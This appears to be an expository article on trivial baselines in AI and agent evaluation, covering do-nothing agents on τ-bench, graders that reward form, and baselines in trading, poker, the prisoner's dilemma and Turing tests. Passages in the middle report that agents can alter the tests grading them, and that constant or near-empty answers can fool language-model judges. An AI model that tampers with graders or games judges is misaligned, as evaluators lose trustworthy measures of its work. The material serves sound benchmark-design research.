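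Individual examples suggest what went wrong. In one task, the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket:

| Change | What the arm did |
|---|---|
| Alphabet soup in place of the dressing | Grasped the soup |
| Dressing removed | Closed its gripper where the dressing usually stood |
| Instruction replaced with random letters | Picked up the dressing as usual |

Grasping the soup could be a reasonable guess about what the user wanted, but grasping empty air is hard to explain unless the model is replaying a familiar movement. Given the third example, passing the tests with new wording is no evidence that the model understands language, because a model that ignores its instructions will pass them easily.

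Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorised movements. Their examples support this, but a drop in success alone would not be enough, because a model that uses its cameras at every step may also misjudge a scene unlike any in its training. Playing back one recorded demonstration per task on the original LIBERO would be a more direct check. If the recordings succeeded 90% of the time, a model's 90% success rate would not be evidence that it uses vision, just as winning the StarCraft battles that open-loop teams could win was not evidence of cooperation.

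Other researchers have since adopted the perturbed tasks. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) uses four kinds of change (objects, positions, wording and goals), with 200 episodes for each kind in each of four groups of tasks. It reports the result for each kind as well as the average, which is important because the average alone can mislead. A model that replayed its training movements might score 90% with new object colours and new wording but 0% with new positions and new goals, and its average of 45% would look like partial skill at everything.

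### When the simple controller is the right one

An engineer could argue that a controller that ignores the scene is sometimes the better design. Eberhard and colleagues point out that it is cheaper because it needs no sensors, and that it can run faster because it never waits for measurements. Finding one good sequence of actions is also easier than finding a good response to every possible situation. Such open-loop control is common in industry for these reasons, often combined with feedback that corrects the remaining errors.

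This reply is convincing for walking on a flat floor. The oscillators trained in two minutes on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 30 minutes on a graphics card, and the oscillators worked better on the real robot. Raffin and colleagues don't claim more than that. Their controller can't recover from a fall, as they note, and they recommend adding feedback where conditions change.

The reply doesn't work for driving, and none of the researchers use it. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy that could not drive a real car.

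Even where the reply justifies the controller, it doesn't justify the benchmark. If oscillators set by a dozen numbers are the best way to make a robot walk, then walking in that test is weak evidence that any other system perceives its surroundings or adapts to them. SAC's policy may well do both, but showing that requires tests in which the oscillators fail, such as ones with random pushes.

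## Why do do-nothing programs pass tests of language-model agents?

A do-nothing program can pass a test if the grader checks only the final result and the starting situation already counts as correct. This is common in tests of customer-service agents, because the right response to many requests is to refuse them. The best-documented example is *τ-bench*, a test from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at the software company Sierra.

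### How τ-bench grades a conversation

The agent plays a customer-service worker for an online shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent receives the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing the company's database. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages contain the numbers 54.04 and 41.64. In general, the score is

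r = r_action × r_output.

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. Otherwise they are 0. The grader does not check the rest of the conversation, so the agent can word its messages however it likes, and no human has to judge them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee success. For example, an agent could pass even if it returned the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which would break the shop's rules.

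The grader is strict when there is something to compare. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) regraded a recorded conversation that had passed. It passed again unchanged but failed when they corrupted one change to the database. A conversation with a wrong required answer also failed.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, check the rules and refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so r_action is 1 for an agent that does nothing. If the task has no required text, r_output is also 1, and the null agent passes.

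*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* compares a null agent with a "spamming" agent that outputs all the data in the database. Which tasks they pass depends on what the grader expects:

| Correct change to the database | Required text | Null agent | Spamming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Passes | Passes |
| None | Something stored in the database | Fails | Passes |
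| None | Something the agent has to work out | Fails | Usually fails |
| Some | Any | Fails | Fails |

The null agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 out of 50) and 6.0% of the retail tasks. The spamming agent passed 40% and 9.6%. The grader only checks whether text is missing, so it doesn't penalize extra text. A real airline would find the spamming agent unacceptable, because it would show one customer everyone else's bookings.

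Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that an empty conversation passes five of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier figure of 6.0% corresponds to about seven tasks. Both counts describe tasks that require no change and no text, and neither source explains the difference. Someone may have corrected two tasks between the counts. The retail floor is about 4% to 6%, far below the airline floor.

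### Does the null agent beat GPT-4o?

Yao and colleagues tested twelve models. On the airline tasks, the null agent scored 38%, higher than the best model, GPT-4o, at 35.2%. On the retail tasks, it scored lower than all twelve models, which ranged from 14.8% to 61.2%.

The lead over GPT-4o is less than three percentage points, or 1.4 tasks, which is too small to support a ranking. The *τ-bench* code repository lists GPT-4o at 42.0%, which would put GPT-4o ahead. The comparison does show that an airline score between 30% and 40% is not evidence that an agent can do the job.

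The null agent passes the same 19 tasks every time and fails the other 31, which require finding a booking and changing it correctly. Some of GPT-4o's passes probably come from those 31, so comparing the two agents' overall scores doesn't show that GPT-4o lacks this skill. Reporting separate pass rates for the two groups of tasks would show how many of its passes come from each.

When Yao and colleagues withheld the airline's rules from GPT-4o, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The null agent, which doesn't know the rules either, scores 38%. GPT-4o probably did worse because it tried to help and made changes that the rules forbid. This suggests that refusal tasks can expose an agent that acts when it shouldn't, but they can't distinguish an agent that understands the rules from one that never acts.

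For the same reason, the test could overstate a given agent's performance by anything from zero to 38 percentage points. The checklist paper describes 38% as the overstatement for every agent, but an agent that reads the rules and refuses deserves its pass. A pass is undeserved only if the agent left the database alone for some other reason, such as a crash or a misunderstanding.

Inaction looks even better on the test's measure of reliability. This measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the estimate for that task is

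C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. An agent that succeeds in two of four tries has a pass^1 of 50% but a pass^2 of only 1/6, because just one of the six possible pairs consists of two successes. The null agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38% for any k. In the repository's figures, GPT-4o falls from 42.0% to 20.0% when all four tries have to succeed, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 46.0% to 22.5%. Both are then far behind the null agent.

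### Is the task at fault, or the grader?

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two conditions that a test must meet:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: the grader's result correctly indicates whether the agent solved the task.

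The null agent's passes violate one of these conditions, but the paper is inconsistent about which. Its main text uses τ-bench as an example of poor task validity. However, its detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and records the flaw under outcome validity, because some tasks have an empty expected answer.

Whether the task or the grader is at fault depends on what counts as solving the task. If it means leaving the database unchanged, the null agent solves the task without having the ability it is meant to test, and the task is at fault. If it means correctly refusing the customer's request, the null agent fails, but the grader passes it anyway. The second interpretation suits customer service better, since a customer who never gets a reply has not been served. Under that interpretation, the repair is to keep the task and check what the agent told the customer.

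The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used tests. They found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. Some of the flaws they measured had nothing to do with trivial agents, and one made scores too low:

| Test | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | A language-model judge accepts an empty reply when a question has no valid answer | A null agent passes 4.4% of tasks |
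| KernelBench (writing code for graphics processors) | The test inputs vary too little | The share of correct programs is overstated by 31 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites have changed since the test's release | One agent's score on browser tasks is 28 points too low |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | An agent can alter the tests that grade it | An agent can score 100% without doing any of the jobs |

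Seven of the ten tests have flawed task validity, but the flaws vary greatly in importance. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, is among the seven only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. Nine of the ten tests were published without a score for any trivial agent, which is a more telling result. The exception was GAIA, a test of general assistants, which reported the results of a search engine.

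### What agents score on the corrected tasks

Sierra and its collaborators have revised τ-bench twice. Barres, one of the developers, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026. τ³-bench included corrections from users, which Sierra says cover the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains.

Correcting errors in a benchmark doesn't necessarily lower a do-nothing program's score, because the program still passes a correctly described task if the right response is to refuse. Removing such tasks lowers the score, as does making the grader check what the agent told the customer.

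Researchers at Princeton tested 13 agents on both the original airline tasks and a cleaned set. Scores ranged from 21.3% to 58.8% in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* and from 32.1% to 83.1% in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The cleaning probably removed about half of the 50 original tasks, since the published percentages are consistent with a cleaned set of 26.

If the 26 are simply a selection from the original 50, a null agent could pass between 0 and 19 of them (73%). The best agent's 83.1% would exceed even the maximum null score, but the weakest agent's 32.1% might not exceed the actual one. Running the null agent on the cleaned set would settle this with almost no effort.

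*TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard from the same Princeton group, uses the older tasks, on which the null agent scores 38%. Half of its 26 entries, which include models released up to August 2025, score below that. The top score is 56%, which becomes (56 − 38)/(100 − 38) = 0.29 on a scale where the null agent scores 0 and a perfect agent scores 1.

OpenAI's o4-mini, in its "High" setting, appears on this leaderboard twice, once at the top with 56% and once with 18%. The model is the same, so the difference probably comes from the software around it.

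Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping tasks. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, needed tasks in which a mistake would have a measurable effect. It removed tasks whose correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, along with tasks that lacked an expected answer or required a transfer to a human. That left 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks. However, the remaining tasks hardly test whether an agent refuses when it should.

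Doing nothing is much less of a problem when every task requires the agent to produce something. In Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, for example, agents work at a command line and the grader inspects the files they leave behind. In *Veritas*, a paper on writing graders automatically, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) checked the graders of both tests with several kinds of attempt, including one that did nothing, and counted any wrong attempt that passed as a defect in the grader.

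### Credit for an empty file

A program that produces nothing can also score well if the grader rewards the form of a submission. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own test, ComtradeBench. The agent downloads trade records page by page from a deliberately unreliable data service, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the cleaned records with a short report and a log.

The original grader never compared the records with the true ones. It checked, for example, whether the number of records matched the number stated in the agent's own report, and whether the log mentioned retries. The researchers submitted several prepared files:

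| Submission | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| Correct records, tidy report and log | 0.987 |
| Invented records, tidy report and log | 0.987 |
| No records, tidy report and log | 0.648 |

In a separate check, correct records with a contradictory report lost about 0.4 points. The grader was therefore scoring the report rather than the data, a clear failure of outcome validity. However, the empty submission is not quite the work of a null agent, because whoever wrote its tidy report knew what the grader rewarded.

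ComtradeBench also had a problem with task validity, because the standard software around the model retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result, leaving the model little to do. On the published leaderboard, a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5.

Correcting only the grader didn't separate the models. With the standard software, all seven models in one experiment submitted identical files, so any grader would give them the same score. The differences appeared fully only when the grader was corrected and the models had to do the work themselves. In a larger comparison under these conditions, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero.

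Llama could download most of the records but then submitted an empty file, and Qwen never made a valid submission, so their zeros are not good evidence of poor decisions. The original grader would have given about two thirds of the marks to an empty file with a tidy report.

### Constant answers to language-model judges

Many tests have no answer key, so a language model judges the responses. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that a program that gives the same answer to every question can score highly with such a judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, the constant answer won 86.5% of comparisons after the test's usual correction for length. It also scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

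Although the program was trivial, the researchers had written its answer to mislead the judge and improved it by search, without access to the test questions. The answer is closer to a memorised sequence than to an arbitrary one. The result shows that someone can deliberately fool the judge, but not that an ordinary irrelevant answer would win. The judges were versions of GPT-4 that are now long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

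A later study, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came closer to testing a true null agent. It gave judges answers that consisted of only a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought process:". The judges, including leading commercial models, often accepted these empty answers even though they had the correct answer to compare with. The researchers then trained a more resistant judge by including similar empty answers among its examples of wrong ones.

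This finding matters more for ordinary scores than the 86.5% does, because an agent that stops after its opening words could get credit by accident, without anyone attacking the judge. WebArena's judge made a similar mistake when it accepted empty replies.

### Doing nothing and tampering with the grader

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of well-known agent tests. One of these tests, FieldWorkArena, sets agents tasks from workplaces such as factories and warehouses. An empty object, a pair of brackets with nothing between them, passed every task.

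The floor of that test was therefore 100%, so a perfect score was no evidence of ability, and the normalised score was undefined because its denominator was zero. The grader accepted an empty object for every task, so it can't have been checking the answers. The τ-bench grader does compare the null agent's result with the expected one, and it passes the agent because the two match.

The Berkeley researchers also got high scores on other tests by attacking the graders. Zhang, Bai and colleagues likewise mention a program that scored 100% on Terminal-Bench and two software-engineering tests, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, without solving any tasks.

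A program that tampers with grading contains detailed information about the grader and acts on it, so it is not a trivial baseline. Finding a weakness in the grader can take considerable skill, though not the skill the test is meant to measure. A null agent, by contrast, contains no information about the task or the grader.

If a null agent passes a task, even honest agents' scores are in doubt, because any agent can pass that task by accident. But honest agents' scores may still be accurate when a program passes by tampering. SWE-Lancer's weakness, for instance, does not affect the score of an agent that leaves the tests alone. An evaluator has to inspect what a particular agent did to find out whether it exploited the weakness, and a null agent's score would not help.

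### Retrying a single model

Simple baselines can also test claims about the software that developers build around a model. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three elaborate agents with simple baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, add steps such as self-criticism, debugging and searching among alternative solutions.

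The baselines called a model again if the program it wrote failed the example tests in the problem description. The "retry" version allowed up to five attempts in all. The "warming" version did the same but made the model's output a little more random with each attempt. The score came from separate hidden tests, so the baselines did not use the grading to choose their answers.

No elaborate agent was significantly more accurate than the warming baseline when both used GPT-4. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more to run, and LATS cost over 50 times as much.

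The retry agent has a trivial design, but it uses GPT-4, which can already solve most of these problems, so its success isn't evidence about whether the model can program. The elaborate agents used the same model, so comparing them with the retry agent shows what their extra steps add beyond repeated tries. On HumanEval, that contribution was too small to detect. If an elaborate agent had beaten a single call to GPT-4, its whole advantage might have come from having more tries.

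Testing a claim about the model requires the opposite comparison, which keeps the surrounding software and removes the model. The rule-following program in ComtradeBench came close to this. It scored 96.8, so the test gave almost no information about the models. The retry agent's score instead shows that HumanEval gave little reason to prefer the elaborate designs.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of work. HumanEval problems are short, and an agent can use their example tests to decide when to try again. A customer-service agent has no such tests, and Yao and colleagues point out that it gets only one chance to serve a customer. If it cancels the wrong flight, trying again may not restore the booking, so a design that prevents the mistake could be worth paying for.

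## Can markets, opponents and judges make a trivial program look skilled?

When an agent's score depends on other participants, such as traders, opponents or human judges, a trivial program can look skilled because of how they behave. A strong program can also look less vulnerable than it is because none of its opponents knows how to attack it.

### Random traders in an efficient market

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade takes place when a buyer's bid is at least as high as a seller's asking price. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. A budget rule kept buyers from bidding more than the item was worth to them and sellers from asking for less than its cost. This rule was enough to bring the market's allocative efficiency close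 to 100%.

Allocative efficiency is the total gain from the trades that take place, divided by the largest total gain possible. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price only divides this gain between the buyer and seller, so it doesn't affect efficiency.

Suppose three buyers value an item at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers can each supply one at a cost of $2, $5 and $9. The total gain is largest when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers, which gives (10 + 8) − (2 + 5) = $11. If the $10 buyer instead buys from the $9 seller and the $8 buyer from the $2 seller, the remaining pair can't trade without a loss. The total gain is then $7, so the efficiency is 7/11, or 64%.

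Now suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs until no more trades are possible. At each meeting, the buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value, and the seller asks for a random amount between its cost and $10. These traders achieve the full $11 gain about 80% of the time, and their average efficiency is 92%. If they ignored their budgets, all six would eventually trade, for a total gain of $6 and an efficiency of 55%.

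The budget rule prevents trades at a loss and makes the most valuable trades happen soonest. The $10 buyer and the $2 seller agree in 40% of their meetings, but the $4 buyer and the $2 seller agree in only 6%.

Gode and Sunder attribute most of the efficiency to the structure of the auction, much as Simon attributed the ant's irregular track to the beach. But an auctioneer doesn't normally know what an item is worth to each buyer, so the traders have to apply the budget rule themselves. That makes them very short scripted programs that contain some information about the task, rather than purely random policies. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original results and finds that they also depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction rules.

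### Efficient trades at the wrong price

Human traders in these auctions also usually settle on the equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many items as sellers want to sell. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. They could also predict the size of the gap from the probabilities alone.

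For example, suppose ten sellers each have a cost of $5 and five buyers each value the item at $10. The equilibrium price is $5, because sellers outnumber buyers and undercut each other. Random traders can't agree on a price below $5, so any variation raises the average price. If they choose prices as before and trade halfway between the bid and the asking price, the average is $7.50. Efficiency is still 100%, because all five buyers eventually buy and each purchase produces a gain of $5. Random traders therefore match competent ones on efficiency in this market but not on price.

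Efficiency is also a score for the whole market, so it doesn't show whether any individual trader is good at making money. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman started from markets where traders used a small set of zero-intelligence strategies and none could gain by switching to another strategy in the set. They then used reinforcement learning to find strategies outside the set that earned more. A market of random traders can therefore be efficient even when a skilled trader could earn more in it.

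### Language models against buying and holding

The usual trivial baseline for an individual investor is buy-and-hold, buying at the start and then doing nothing. Language models reportedly beat it in several tests. In *StockBench* (2025), buying and holding returned 0.4% over four months, while most models returned more than that and several of them returned more than 2%.

These results are weaker than they sound, because an investor who kept everything in cash would have finished only 0.4 points behind the baseline. The baseline's largest fall from its peak was 15.2%, while the best agents' were about 11% to 14%. But a program that kept a quarter of its money in cash and the rest in stocks would have fallen by only about 11%, without making any forecasts.

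Investors therefore separate an agent's return into two parts. Leaving out interest on cash,

agent's return = α + β × market's return + chance.

Beta (β) measures how strongly the agent's return follows the market, and alpha (α) is the average return that the market doesn't explain. An agent that always keeps half its money in an index fund has a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of zero. It beats buy-and-hold whenever the market falls and loses to it whenever the market rises, but neither result measures its skill at choosing stocks.

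*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six agents that used public prices and news headlines. Some beat SPY, a fund that tracks an index of large US companies, but a simple trend-following rule made more than any of them. The agents bought the stocks with the best news, but their news scores did not predict returns, and they earned as much without the headlines. A year of single runs was too short to distinguish most of the models, so the trend rule's lead could also be partly luck.

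A year is too short to distinguish skill from luck, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent's true lead over the index is 5 percentage points a year, and chance varies the yearly lead with a standard deviation of 15 points. After T years, the average lead has a standard error of 15/√T points. A 5-point average lead reaches twice its standard error only after 36 years.

Results on single stocks are even less reliable. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents often beat buy-and-hold in live trading, but no agent was consistently ahead across all assets. With GPT-4.1, an agent called InvestorAgent made 40.83% on Tesla stock and 3.79% on BMRN stock. With Claude Sonnet 4, it lost 6.89% on BMRN. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) also reports that good results in one market over 50 days did not carry over to others. It attributes this to markets requiring different skills, but the same pattern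 would appear if the good results were mostly luck.

Stricter comparisons have been less favourable to language models. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) re-examines two published strategies, FinMem and FinAgent, and finds that both do worse than buying and holding once the test controls for biases. FinMem traded far too often, which added to its transaction costs.

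Agents have also done poorly outside research tests. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two large groups of agents set up by users. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and one lost money and did worse than a benchmark for retail investors. The other group contained 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency for three weeks. If each had an independent 50% chance of beating the market each week, about 438 would have beaten it all three weeks, and a leaderboard of those agents would look impressive even if none had any skill.

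Market exposure and luck are therefore the first explanations to rule out when a trading agent beats buy-and-hold. These results don't exclude skill in agents with better information. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* notes that an agent with proprietary data would be a different system from the six it describes.

### Poker: folding every hand

In two-player ("heads-up") no-limit Texas hold'em, one player pays a fixed amount called the big blind into the pot before each hand, and the other pays half as much. The players swap roles after every hand. A program that always folds gives up its cards at the first opportunity, so it loses one big blind in half of the hands and half a big blind in the others:

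½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

In two-player poker, a program that always folds loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. No opponent can make it lose more, and it loses less if the opponent sometimes folds first.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, compared this with how much strong programs could lose. They tested four entrants from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016, Slumbot and Act1. Their method, local best response, plays against a program while having access to its strategy:

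1. At the start of a hand, treat all of the opponent's possible private cards as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, based on how often its strategy takes that action with each pair of cards.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

The assumption in step 3 is crude, so a perfect opponent could win more than this method does. But the method plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what the program could lose.

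| Program | Loss per hand to an exploiting opponent, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Always fold | 0.75 |
| Act1 (2016) | at least 3.3 |
| Slumbot (2016) | at least 4.0 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | at least 4.8 |
| Hyperborean (2013) | at least 5.1 |
| Always call | about 50 |
| Random legal action | at least 81 |

Lisý and Bowling conclude that, allowing for sampling error, all four competition programs could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what a program that always folds would lose. They attribute most of this loss to how the programs group similar cards to make the game small enough to solve.

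Constant policies can differ greatly in the worst case. Always calling loses heavily because an opponent can wait until all the cards are out and then bet its whole stack of 200 big blinds whenever it is more likely than not to win. The opponent makes this bet in about half of the hands and wins it three quarters of the time, so it gains ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

The competition instead measures average results against the other entrants. The top three programs of 2016 finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. A program that always folded could lose up to 0.75 per hand against the same opponents, so it would probably finish far behind. Always folding is safer against an opponent built to exploit the policy it faces, but the competition programs are much better at beating ordinary opponents. The two measures can also rank strong programs differently. For example,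 Slumbot beat Act1 in their match, but Act1 was harder to exploit.

Real opponents don't have access to a program's strategy, which makes the worst case less likely, but some of the weaknesses were simple to exploit. Local best response won between 0.4 and 1.0 big blinds per hand even when it could only fold or call.

A failure to exploit a program is not evidence that it is safe. Against one program that did not group cards, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand using only the bets the program had prepared for, but won 2.4 big blinds per hand using 56 bet sizes.

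Always folding is safe only because the rules limit its loss to the blinds. The competition programs appeared safe because their opponents weren't exploiting them. Lisý and Bowling did not test the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, though they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

### Tit for Tat depends on who else enters

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the field of opponents more clearly, because the programs that play it can be only a line or two long. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

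Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for two tournaments in this game. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. This makes it a closed-loop policy, unlike a program that always cooperates or always defects, but it needs to remember only one move.

Tit for Tat can at best draw a match, and at worst it finishes 5 points behind. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so for each round in which it outscores the opponent by 5 points, there is an earlier round in which the opponent outscored it by 5. It wins tournaments by drawing many high-scoring matches while more aggressive programs lower each other's scores.

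Whether this works depends on the other entrants. Suppose ten programs each play every other program once, with 200 rounds per match:

| Field of ten programs | Score of Tit for Tat | Score of Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tit for Tat, 5 Always Defect | 3,395 | 1,820 |
| 2 Tit for Tat, 8 Always Defect | 2,192 | 1,808 |
| 1 Tit for Tat, 9 Always Defect | 1,791 | 1,804 |
| 1 Tit for Tat, 1 Always Defect, 8 Always Cooperate | 4,999 | 8,204 |

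In a field of defectors, Tit for Tat wins if one other entrant also plays it, because the two copies earn 600 points each when they meet, while two defectors earn only 200 each. Without that second copy, Tit for Tat narrowly loses. It loses by much more when most entrants cooperate unconditionally, because Always Defect then earns 1,000 points against each of them.

A constant policy again does better in the worst case. Always Defect scores at least 200 points in a match whatever its opponent does, while Tit for Tat can score as little as 199. In most of these fields, that one-point advantage is very small compared with the points gained by cooperating.

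Axelrod's results show the same dependence. He found that Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if it had been entered. It was entered in the second and finished 24th, because some of the new entrants exploited its tolerance of single defections. Tit for Tat's success depended on both its simple rule and a field with enough programs that would cooperate. Its two tournament wins are good evidence that it does well in fields like Axelrod's, but not that it is the best strategy in general.

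### ELIZA in the Turing test

In a Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner, or "witness", and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum developed in 1966, is a useful baseline. It follows simple rules that pick out phrases in a message and fit them into prepared replies, often questions.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, included ELIZA in a public online test. They then ran a controlled test with paid participants, which they describe in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). In both, the judge talked to one witness for up to five minutes. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), they had each judge talk to a human and a machine at the same time and choose the human. The table shows how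 often judges took each witness for a human:

| Witness | 2023 test | 2024 test | 2026 three-party test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% (best prompt) | 50% | – |
| GPT-4 | 50% (best prompt) | 54% | – |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | – | – | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | – | – | 36% |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | – | – | 73% |
| Human | 66% | 67% | – |

A machine usually passes if judges do no better than chance, which means a pass rate of about 50%. But as Jones and Bergen point out, a witness that said nothing could also reach 50%, because the judges would have to guess. In the 2024 test, judges caught ELIZA in 78% of games, so they were paying attention and could recognise a weak program. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's score.

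ELIZA scored 22% even though its rules don't involve understanding a conversation, partly because of what judges expected a machine to sound like. Some judges in 2023 thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. It also lacked the long-windedness and eagerness to help that judges associated with language models, and its cautious replies rarely contained factual errors. When judges in 2024 identified ELIZA as a machine, they mostly cited unnatural replies and a failure to follow the conversation.

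ELIZA's lead over GPT-3.5 in 2023 is weak evidence about the two programs. The lead was only two percentage points, and GPT-3.5 played 79 games with its best prompt. In judges' first games, before they had any practice, ELIZA scored 15% and GPT-3.5 scored 26%, though these figures come from even fewer games.

The language models' scores also depended heavily on the researchers' choice of prompt. The persona prompt, which told GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, doubled the model's pass rate. The researchers chose this persona after trying several prompts and models, though the models still had to be capable of playing it. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants.

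Like the automatic judges that accepted empty answers with a plausible opening, the human judges often relied on form. In 2024, 43% of the reasons they gave concerned linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. They often took spelling mistakes as a sign that the writer was human. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a "mindless program" won the first Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition held in 1991, after misleading judges partly by imitating human typing errors.

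Critics of the Turing test often use ELIZA as evidence that people are too easily fooled. Gonçalves (2025) replies in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that this criticism derives largely from Weizenbaum's influential reinterpretation of the test and is unfair to Turing's own argument. The pass rates only partly support the critics, since judges recognised ELIZA in more than three quarters of games in every test. But Turing predicted that machines would eventually fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes, and some later writers treated this figure as the pass mark. ELIZA reached 27% among the paid participants in the three-party test, so a score of 30% would be hardly any evidence of skill.

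The result also depends on who the judges are. With the persona prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 passed in 65% of games with paid participants but only 45% with psychology students. Small samples add further uncertainty. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran a Finnish version of the test, in which judges gave 17 correct and 16 incorrect final verdicts and were undecided in three games. The model met the researchers' preset criterion for passing. But with only 33 definite verdicts, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the judges may have been considerably better than chance at recognising the model.

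## How can the environment's share of a score be measured?

A trivial program's score shows only what that program gets without skill, and another simple program might get more. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that cover whole classes of policies. Some concern how much observations can help, and others concern how easily random choices lead to a good policy. None gives the environment's share of a score as a percentage, and no measure could do so for every test.

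### The value of feedback

The value of feedback is the best average score of any closed-loop policy minus the best average score of any open-loop policy. It can't be negative, because a closed-loop policy is free to ignore what it observes. For the ten doors, it depends on whether the environment redraws the signs before each episode and on how the test counts:

| Signs | Scoring rule | Best closed-loop score | Best fixed list | Value of feedback |
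|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Doors opened | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed | Pass if all ten open | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Redrawn | Doors opened | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Redrawn | Pass if all ten open | 100% | 0.1% | 99.9 points |

When the signs are redrawn, the same ability to read them accounts for half of the best possible score under one rule and almost all of it under the other.

A value of zero means that some fixed list of actions does as well as any agent that uses observations, though that list may be hard to find.

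The result also depends on how strictly an evaluator defines "open-loop". If an open-loop program is allowed to read all ten redrawn signs once from the entrance, the value of feedback falls from five doors to zero.

In real environments, nobody knows the best policy of either kind, so an evaluator has to search for both. If the search fails to find the best list, the estimated value of feedback is too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 different lists on the fixed signs and learns only whether each one opened all ten doors. There is about a 90% chance that the evaluator would miss the right list and put the value of feedback at 100 points, when it is really zero.

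Similarly, in the deterministic version of the Atari game Freeway, the Brute's search for fixed lists of actions ended about 31 points behind the learning agent DQN, although the true value of feedback was zero.

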